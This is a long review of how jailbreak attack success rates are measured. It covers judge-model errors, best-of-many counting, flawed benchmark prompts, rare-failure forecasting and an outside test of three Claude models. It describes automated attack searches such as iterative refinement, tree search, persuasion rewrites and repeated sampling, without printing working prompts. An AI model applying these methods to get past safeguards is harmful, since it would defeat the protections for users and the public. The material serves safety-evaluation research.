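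Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and tested this with 37 jailbreaks. They applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests given to Dolphin, which would have answered them anyway, and to multiple-choice exam questions given to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that had been best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. This explains why refusal-based scorers ranked the jailbreaks backwards.

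The target models were still vulnerable to some jailbreaks. A few jailbreaks kept the quality of the answers high, and choosing the best of all the jailbreaks for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 on each of three models. The researchers warn that they haven't tested whether the rubric remains reliable when an attacker optimises against it.

### Three studies from March 2026

Biskupski and Kleber ran the broadest comparison, starting with 37 general-purpose models and five styles of instruction. They dropped those that couldn't produce a readable verdict or made too many mistakes, which left 12 models and three styles for the full test. The test used 534 labelled items in eight categories, from illegal activity to factual accuracy. GPT-4o with instructions to reason step by step did best, with an F1 of 0.96. Models with at least 32 billion parameters generally did best with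 elaborate instructions, while most smaller models did best with simpler ones.

The researchers also ran each of the 12 models five times on the same items. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%, and smaller models were often more consistent than larger ones. This test measured only consistency, so a judge that made the same mistake every time would still score well.

The 0.96 result is encouraging, but one person supplied all the labels, so the researchers could not measure agreement between human labelers. Only 34 of the items were jailbreaks, and the researchers balanced the items between failures and harmless cases. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to assess harmful text, and content filters blocked so many requests that the researchers had to exclude three of OpenAI's reasoning models.

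*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that takes a reply with a known label, alters it, and checks the judge's verdict on the new version. Some alterations should not change the verdict, such as extra blank lines, indentation, a paraphrase, or a longer version with the same content. In the discrimination test, another model rewrites the reply so that the correct label changes, and the judge should change its verdict too.

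Four judges from 2025 or earlier were tested on material from four benchmarks. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on two of those benchmarks, averaged over the judges.

| Alteration | HarmBench | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 68% | 83% |
| Layout, three kinds | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
| Correct label reversed | 63% | 50% |

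The judges had more trouble with layout than with paraphrases on HarmBench replies, and more trouble with paraphrases than with layout on Fortress. No judge did well on every test. Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest and had the highest average on both benchmarks, but its scores on individual HarmBench tests ranged from 38% to 93%.

The 68% for exact copies suggests that altering the text caused only some of the mistakes. The test compares each verdict with the expected label, so a judge that mislabeled the original reply would probably also mislabel a copy with extra blank lines. The test also used only ten replies from each of these benchmarks, so a single verdict could move a score by as much as ten percentage points. The study is better at showing that such failures happen than at ranking the four judges.

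The judges made different kinds of errors on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of 16 violations that the researchers had planted in transcripts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of 16 corrected transcripts. Both were right 81% of the time, but a tester who swapped one for the other would get a different success rate.

The third study had no human labels. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an attacker model against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with five harmful goals for each, and had the same three models score every reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a reply a 4 or 5. The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, and in all four, all three judges gave the successful reply a 4 or 5.

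The judges disagreed mostly about whether to score a refusal as 1 or 2. In one case, two judges scored a response as a flat refusal, while the third gave it a point for acknowledging the purpose of the request. Such differences affect the average score but not the number of successes. Owiredu-Ashley reports that in several other rounds a single judge would have produced a false positive or false negative, but without human labels, "false" can only mean that the other judges outvoted it.

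A third of the verdicts came from a model scoring its own reply. Earlier research on ordinary tasks found that judges tend to favour their own output, and in a safety test this could lead a model to miss its own failures. A researcher could check for this bias by comparing Claude's scores for its own replies with the other judges' scores for them, then checking whether Claude scores other models' replies just as leniently. The study's design allows this, but Owiredu-Ashley concludes that one conversation per goal and target is too little data to show the size of any bias or even its direction.

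### When the choice of judge reverses a ranking

If a judge were wrong equally often about every model, its success rates would be off but it could still put the models in the right order. Data from 2024 show that this can't be taken for granted. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, scored the same attacks with a rule-based judge, which looks for refusal phrases, and with GPT-4. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, returned to those results and picked out this pair:

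| Judge | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 36% |

Haiku looks safer than the other model in the first row but more vulnerable in the second. The rule-based judge counted fewer successful attacks on Haiku than the other judge did, although refusal-phrase matching usually counts too many. Haiku may often have complied while using one of the listed refusal phrases.

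This is the most striking pair in the original data, which cover five versions of the attack. The two judges rank the models in opposite orders in two versions, and both rate Haiku as more vulnerable in another two. In the fifth, GPT-4 put both models at 100%. All the rates are even percentages, which would fit a test of 50 requests. If so, the rule-based judge's result favoring Haiku rests on eight requests and could be chance, while GPT-4's result favoring Sonnet is harder to dismiss.

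In a second comparison in the same 2024 paper, the judges hardly differ. For the strongest attacks on ten models, GPT-4 and another prompted judge both gave a success rate of 100% every time, and the two other scorers gave rates between 86% and 98%. When almost every attack works, judges are likely to give similar scores, so their agreement here is weak evidence that they would agree on a more robust model.

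Nguyen and colleagues found reversals among attacks. The family that came first with refusal-phrase matching and with the fine-tuned classifier came last with the rubric, and the rubric's own winner, at 52.7%, managed 6.7% with the classifier. Yet the order of the target models survives. Averaged over the eight attacks, the rates are:

| Scorer | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
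| Refusal-phrase matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Rubric | 10% | 23% | 47% |

Large differences between models can evidently still show up when the scorer is poor, at least when they are averaged over several kinds of attack. These results are much less reliable for choosing an attack for further testing.

Reversals happen when a judge makes more mistakes about one model than another. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 sometimes replied with step-by-step instructions in which the steps were blank. GPT-4 gave these replies the maximum score, and the rule-based judge also counted them as successful attacks, but the problem was rare with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate about both models. A judge that is right 80% of the time about each of two equally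 vulnerable models can report attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other if it misses more failures in the first and raises more false alarms about the second. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target model and each attack.

### Panels, audits and written criteria

One response to unreliable judges is to take a majority vote among several. If three judges each make mistakes on 10% of replies, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. In the AgentHarm test, the best panel of three was right 91% of the time, the same as the best single judge. Two very different scorers both gave the wrong score to the blank instructions from Claude 2.1, so a vote between them would not have corrected the error.

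Asking a judge to check its own work is even less promising. When Biskupski and Kleber had six models review their first verdicts, nearly every combination of model and instructions performed worse after the review. A panel of judges may be more useful for choosing which replies people should read, since a split vote is easy to detect and often indicates a borderline case.

A human audit can find mistakes that all the judges share if it includes some replies that no judge flagged. In the invented example, 12 failures are among the 984 replies that the judge labeled harmless, and a random sample of 100 of those replies would miss all 12 about 27% of the time. Auditors need a larger sample when failures are rare, and a separate sample for each target model if they want to compare models.

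Five human ratings cost about $1.84 per reply at the price Souly and colleagues paid, so rating 300 replies from each of two models would cost about $1,100. Rating replies about malware or biology would cost far more, because the raters would have to be experts.

The audit should also cover how the tester selects replies. If an attack counts as successful when any one of many attempts succeeds, the judge has many chances to raise a false alarm. A judge with a 2% false positive rate and independent errors will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 87% of the time. A judge that performs very well on single replies could therefore be useless for measuring best-of-100 success.

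Clearer written criteria address a different cause of error. In the StrongREJECT comparison, prompted judges did better when their instructions focused on harm rather than refusal, and better still when they focused on usefulness, although the judges may have differed in other ways too. A rubric's accuracy also depends on the model that applies it. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the StrongREJECT rubric to Qwen3-30B, they noted that the original accuracy figures no longer applied.

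### Judge error and human disagreement

A judge can also differ from the reference label because people disagree about the reply, as they often do over the harms that Feffer and colleagues called dissentive. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that studies seldom define success precisely enough for a judge's accuracy to be very informative, even when the judge only has to decide whether the target complied.

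Some of the errors attributed to judge models in these studies may be disagreements with the annotators. Biskupski and Kleber read GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts and found that the few unsatisfactory ones came from interpreting the task differently than the annotator did, and were not necessarily incorrect. They had only one annotator, so they could not tell whether other people would have agreed with the model.

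Using several raters can reveal disagreement only if the researchers keep the individual ratings. A reply rated 3 by all five raters has the same median as one rated 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, even though raters disagreed only about the second. StrongREJECT's comparison uses the median and gives no figure for how much its five raters agreed. In 2020, Xu and colleagues collected crowdworkers' guesses about public opinion, which preserve some information about disagreement.

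Giving raters clearer instructions can show why they disagree. If they agree more after reading a better definition, the first one was probably ambiguous. If they still disagree, they may have different views of what is harmful, and hiring more raters will measure that disagreement but not resolve it.

Suppose five people label 100 replies and agree unanimously on 80. Two judge models each differ from the majority label on ten replies, so both are 90% accurate. If the first model differs only on disputed replies and the second only on unanimous ones, the second has made ten clear mistakes and the first has made none. The tester can also separate unanimous from disputed labels when reporting the target model's failure rate. If all five people call 30 of the replies failures, the rate is 30% counting only those and 50% counting the 20 disputed replies as well.

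## What an attack success rate can and cannot measure

Even if people agreed about every reply and a judge model labelled them all correctly, an attack success rate (ASR) would describe only how one model responded to a particular set of prompts under particular settings. Readers usually want to draw broader conclusions, such as whether one model is safer than another. In a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASRs often fail to support such conclusions, and set out conditions under which ASRs would support them.

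### The rate and the quantity behind it

They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial, but a doctor who prescribes the new treatment relies on a claim about other patients, whose survival rate nobody has observed. Statisticians call that unknown rate the estimand, and the observed rate is an estimate of it.

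An ASR is also an estimate, so a tester has to say what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a threat model in three parts:

- *A success criterion, s*, which determines whether a given reply to a given request is a failure.
- *A distribution of goals, D*, which covers the harmful requests of interest and how likely each one is.
- *Conditions, C*, which cover the attacker's access, information, resources and methods.

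An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack, run under specified conditions, achieves a goal drawn at random from a distribution of goals, by a given standard of success. In practice, testers approximate the standard with a judge and the distribution with a list of prompts, and either approximation can be poor. They also have to decide how many attempts to allow for each goal.

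Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet two requirements, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities they are meant to estimate, their estimands, are worth comparing. A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each ASR is a sound estimate of its own estimand. The definition of success also has to be sensible, because even a very accurate measure of how often replies contain the word "hibiscus" would not help a tester assess safety.

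Running the same procedure on two models doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because one developer may have trained on the test questions. A comparison can also be valid when the procedures differ. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it can define toxic speech the same way in both.

### One try against 392

The paper's clearest example of a failure of coherence is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. They attacked Llama 2 13B by changing its sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each next word. For each request, they collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a classifier determined whether it counted as a success. The reported ASR was 0.89. They compared this with an attack that takes 500 steps to adjust text added to the request.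 For this attack, they took only one reply, to the final version of the request, and the ASR was 0.31.

The first figure is a best-of-392 rate and the second is a one-shot rate. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

An attack that almost never works on any single try can therefore score far above 0.31 if it gets enough tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives the rival search 392 tries, using the intermediate versions it produced. Without that test, the two figures can't show which attack is stronger.

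The 98% applies only if every request has the same 1% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows the chance to vary between requests. It describes the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and fits the curve's two parameters, α and β, to a small number of tries per request. Under that model, the success rate after N tries is

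1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 99, the average chance per try is still 1%, but the rate after 392 tries is 80%, because some requests are close to hopeless.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. The spread of success chances across requests also explains this result. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed at one setting and the rest never do, while all 100 succeed a fifth of the time at another, both settings have a one-shot rate of 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is 20% at the first and almost 100% at the second. Most of the advantage that Huang and colleagues attributed to the settings came from counting the best of many tries. On the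 smaller Llama 2 7B, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with randomness, so the settings may have some effect of their own.

### Is a jailbreak better than asking again?

A best-of-K result needs a baseline with the same number of tries. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and gave each method about 50 tries per request, but they tried the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with sampling set to be very random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 88% (±4 points) on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%.

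The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. The 83% is probably also too high as a measure of harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the same model with 50 other requests, 100 replies to each and a more ordinary level of randomness. The classifier from Huang's study, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, counted 80% of the requests as successes. A judge with the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores how useful a reply is, counted 50%. One researcher read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the replies were incoherent and only contained words from the request.

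Even 42% is far above the 0% that every scorer found with a single reply per request. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of what a persistent user could get from this model. To count as effective, a jailbreak that needs 50 tries should succeed more often than 50 plain requests.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed that changing the number of replies allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against the model Vicuna, an attack with a fixed template scored 32% with one reply per request, and a search that repeatedly reworded the request scored 64% with up to 25 replies. When both had at most five replies, the template scored 66% and the search 16%. The researchers had also cut the search from five starting points to one, so the number of replies alone doesn't explain the reversal. They recommend reporting success at several reply limits, which would let readers see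 where one attack overtakes another.

Tries can also differ in kind. Suppose a tester has three reusable prompts and tries each of them once on five goals. Prompt A works on goals 1 and 2, prompt B on goals 2 and 3, and prompt C on goal 4. The same 15 results give three different rates:

| Way of counting | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Best single prompt | 2 of 5 | 40% |
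| Any prompt that works | 4 of 5 | 80% |

Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both the second and the third. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a gap of this kind for two families of attack on three models. The share of prompts broken by at least one version of an attack was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single version. A rate for one version can therefore hide how many requests the whole family can get through, although a best-of-K rate can exaggerate how well an attack works per try.

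### How judge errors change the rate

Measurement validity depends partly on the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If a is the true success rate, correctly flagged failures make up TPR × a of all replies on average, and false alarms add FPR × (1 − a):

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The formula explains how, in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, one judge can score two equally vulnerable models at 46% and 60%:

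| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Model A's measured attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. Model B looks 14 points worse only because the judge flags its replies more readily. More test prompts would make both figures more precise but would not remove the gap.

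The same thing can happen when comparing different attacks on the same model. Some attacks add nonsense text to a request, which can make the target give rambling replies that judges wrongly count as successes. Such an attack can have a higher ASR than a better one that produces more coherent replies.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

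This gives 0.30/0.60, or 50%, for both models in the table. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who devised it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula requires a judge that flags real failures more often than harmless replies, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the TPR is only slightly higher than the FPR, the correction becomes unstable. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, a one-point error in the measured ASR changes the corrected rate by ten points.

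### When failures are rare

Take a target with a true rate of 1% and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The expected ASR is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.85%

Real failures contribute only 0.9 of those 5.85 points, or about 15%. The measured rate is nearly six times the true rate. If a repair halved the true rate, the ASR would fall only from 5.85% to 5.43%, and the repair would appear to have almost no effect.

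The correction recovers the 1% exactly only if the tester knows the exact error rates, which is never the case. If the tester believes the FPR is 4% when it is really 5%, the corrected rate is 2.2%. If the tester believes it is 6%, the corrected rate is below zero. Taking the TPR to be 80% instead of 90% changes the answer only from 1% to 1.1%. Human labelling should therefore go mostly to harmless replies here. Estimating an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,800 human-labelled harmless replies.

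*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate human labelling that narrows it. A tester who publishes only the corrected rate hides most of the uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's measured error rates for every model assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. That assumption is false for the models in the table above. The paper also covers another correction, which starts from the failure rate people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it with the judge's labels. Say people find failures in 3% of 200 replies, while the judge flags 8% of those 200 and 7% of the full 10,000. The judge's figures suggest that the labelled sample was slightly worse than average, so the method, in its simplest version, lowers the estimate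 by one percentage point to 2%. The method needs human labels for each model's own replies.

According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of transaction agents, when a judge flags no failures, the true failure rate can't be bounded without independent human data. If human review has shown that the judge catches 20% of failures, zero flags in 1,000 independent replies imply a true rate below about 1.5%, five times the limit for a perfect judge. If nobody has measured the share of failures the judge catches, that share could be close to zero and the true rate could be anything.

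All of this applies to one reply per goal. For a best-of-K rate, the TPR and FPR must describe the whole procedure, including how it selects replies, because false positives accumulate over repeated tries. However, if a judge tends to repeat the same mistake on the same request, the false positives will be concentrated in fewer goals.

### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

Correcting for judge errors cannot fix a bad list of prompts. The 160 requests in Chu's study were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI companies, with ten requests for each of 16 kinds of violation. Without any jailbreak, success rates ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were innocuous, such as a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence.

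They then checked the ten prompts about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. One asks for something the policy clearly prohibits, seven are borderline and two are clearly acceptable. Many ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign material, but don't give the details it would need. Llama 3 responded to some by asking for more information, and it refused the one clear violation.

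Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. That conclusion is hard to defend when only one prompt in ten clearly asks for something banned. Whether the seven borderline prompts count as violations depends partly on how broadly one reads the policy's ban on "facilitating" political campaigning, and a stricter reader could count more of them. Researchers who use a test that depends so heavily on interpretation need to state which interpretation they applied.

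Harmless prompts can also reverse a safety ranking. If 30 of 100 prompts labeled harmful are actually harmless, a model that answers those 30 and refuses the other 70 has an ASR of 30%. A model that refuses the 30 harmless prompts but answers 20 of the dangerous ones has an ASR of 20% and ranks as safer.

Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness. An ASR of 60% for adult content and 20% for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were milder, since nobody calibrates their difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues allow one exception, which is when both sets of prompts reflect the harmful requests users actually send. The rates then show which kind of harm the model produces more readily in use.

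Even a well-chosen list leaves open what counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) points out that people may judge the same content differently across languages and cultures. A benchmark with one fixed judge, such as HarmBench, applies the same criterion throughout, even where it may not suit the people affected.

### What the critique leaves standing

Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend their argument to red teaming meant to prove that a failure exists. If a chatbot prints a real customer's phone number, the tester has shown that it can leak personal data, no matter how many tries it took. The number of tries does matter for deciding how urgent the repair is.

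*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), an earlier workshop version, concluded that ASRs "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper softens this position by giving conditions for comparing them, which is more useful and easier to defend. Its evidence is also limited. The new experiments use Llama 2 models from 2023, and the paper examines a handful of well-cited published comparisons. These cases show that serious mistakes got into the literature, but not what share of comparisons are wrong.

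Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the critique but rejects the conclusion, which some people draw from it, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur's argument is that the value of a test depends on how common the failure is, and that anyone can calculate it beforehand. If 520 independent prompts produce no failure, the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The numbers needed grow quickly as failures become rarer:

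| Failure rate | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Prompts needed for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for the first row of the table and far too small for the others. This supports using benchmarks to measure common failures, but is weaker support for using them to rank models, which takes more data. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. With AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

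Kaur claims that, at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The calculation is right, but it compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, which predict about five failures and about three. One failure is fewer than either, so it favours the lower rate, as a clean result does, and a clean benchmark doesn't cancel out a failure that somebody has found.

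The table's figures also hold only if prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of near-identical prompts. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. An adaptive search is a more extreme case. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again with no knowledge of the first.

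Kaur's most useful idea for red teaming is to judge an attack by how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If a campaign instead succeeds against 90% of both kinds, the tester learns nothing from a failure. A high ASR doesn't distinguish the two campaigns. To tell them apart, a tester has to try the method on a model known to have the fault and on one known to be acceptable, and the latter may be hard to find.

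Benchmark prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is expected, since most users aren't attacking the model. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so how closely the benchmarks resemble them is still unknown.

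### Estimating failures at deployment scale

A company whose model answers billions of queries needs to know about failures that an ordinary test set would not show. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, try to forecast these failures. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has drawn only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

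The method is based on how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. For many distributions, if p is the riskiest query's probability, the logarithm of −ln p falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.03% (−ln p = 8) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1.8% (−ln p = 4), then −ln p has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If that pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 14%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 37%. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

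"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested whether a small set of queries can predict the highest risk in a much larger set. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information written by another model. When 900 queries were used to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. This margin is wide, since the true value behind a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. However, a test that reports zero failures gives no forecast.

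The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. Most of the experiments calculate the model's probability of producing a particular harmful text or keyword instead of using a judge. This avoids judge errors, but covers only the replies that the researchers specified.

Other researchers estimate the probability that a single query produces a harmful reply. If that probability is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 ordinary replies will contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that importance sampling gives usable estimates of probabilities that small from 500 samples. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model, collect replies from it, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version.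 If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

The method is weak on failures that the original model would produce but the unsafe version almost never does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that such a reply gets an enormous weight when it does turn up, which can ruin the estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by sampling from the original and repeatedly shifting effort to the half-written replies that seem most likely to end in a failure. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) cautions that existing estimators are still fragile for the rarest failures and sometimes return zero when the true probability isn't zero.

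Any of these methods that uses a judge needs an extremely accurate one. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, even a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms for every real failure.

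## Reports from use on deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models, or commercial models that their makers have since replaced. In 2026, outside researchers and AI companies reported automated searches against models then in use. These reports are more informative about current products, but they are harder to check because the testers do not publish the successful attacks.

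### An outside test of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a test that the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran without Anthropic's involvement on Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1. The attackers were open models without safety training that had access only to the targets' text output. The attack goals came from a list of 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

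The test used four kinds of search:

- *Fixed alterations.* A program makes one of six preset changes to the request and ignores the reply.
- *Persuasion.* The attacker rewrites the request once, with no feedback.
- *Iterative refinement.* The attacker reads the target's last reply and revises its prompt, up to 12 times in each of eight parallel runs.
- *Tree search.* The attacker writes several revisions at once. A scorer rates the replies, and the program develops the most promising prompts and drops the rest, for up to three steps.

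A first scorer flagged apparent successes during the attack. Five judge models from five companies other than Anthropic then reviewed every flagged reply, and a reply counted as a success if at least four of them rated it harmful. Each cell gives the confirmed success rate, followed in brackets by the share of flagged replies that the judges confirmed.

| Search | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
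|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% (54%) | 5.0% (60%) | 8.8% (94%) |
| Iterative refinement | 7.7% (16%) | 4.7% (30%) | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.0% (55%) | 0.4% (54%) | 7.6% (72%) |
| Fixed alterations | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |

The iterative figures cover only part of the list, and a different part for each model. The other rows use the same requests throughout.

The panel rejected more than half of the 6,840 replies it reviewed. Its review made the most difference for iterative refinement against Opus 4.8, where it reduced the share of attempts flagged from about 49% under the first scorer (calculated from the table) to 7.7%. False alarms add up in any best-of-K count, and eight runs of up to 12 revisions give the scorer up to 96 chances to flag a reply wrongly.

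The panel's review also nearly closed a gap between two models. On tree search, the first round of scoring flagged about 16% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 9% against Fable 5.1, which made the newer model look much safer. After the review, the two rates were almost level. The researchers had used a different first scorer for Fable 5.1, and the panel upheld nearly everything it flagged. The panel never saw the replies that the first scorers passed as harmless, so a scorer with a higher bar for flagging replies may also have missed more real failures. Fable 5.1's reported rate could therefore be a larger underestimate than Opus 4.8's.

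### How much depends on the panel

The study's June 2026 version used three judges and reported 11.5% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8. One of them upheld at least 99% of the cases it was given, and Franco writes that the voting rule "degenerated to a single vote". The revised figure, with five judges, is 8.5%.

The new judges also differ, with GPT-6 Astra Pro labeling 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%. The next table pools results from tree search and persuasion, the two methods used on all three models, and varies how many judges must agree.

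| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least four (the study's rule) | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Franco argues that the panel's quirks don't affect the gaps between models, because the same panel judged every model. The table doesn't support this for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Going from one judge to all five divides Opus 4.8's rate by more than seven and Fable 5.1's by about 2.4, which reverses their order. The finding that Fable 5 was the hardest to attack is much better supported, because Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row.

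Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded about as often against Fable 5 (9.7%) as against Opus 4.8 (10.1%), and Franco concludes that most of the difference came from how often each model declined to engage. I'd be wary of using that calculation to compare harm, because an empty reply doesn't help an attacker.

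The requests Fable 5 answered may also have been milder than those Opus 4.8 answered, so the two recalculated rates aren't directly comparable. Under persuasion, the gap remains either way, at 0.7% against 3.1%.

Some of the empty replies could come from a separate filter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity uses, which may be why attacks in that category succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.2% against Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 did worst of the three models on misinformation.

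The researchers claim that Fable 5.1, the newest model, was the least robust, but they attacked it with a newer attacker model and never retested Fable 5 with that attacker. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should have done better in all the tests, whereas tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. That counts against a general advantage, but the newer attacker could still be better at persuasion, where most of the gap lies. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain.

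People checked only small samples of the results. About a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted, so auditors have to read each reply to the end. The paper cuts off its example replies before any usable content. The list of requests includes topics such as medical, legal and financial advice, where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harm.

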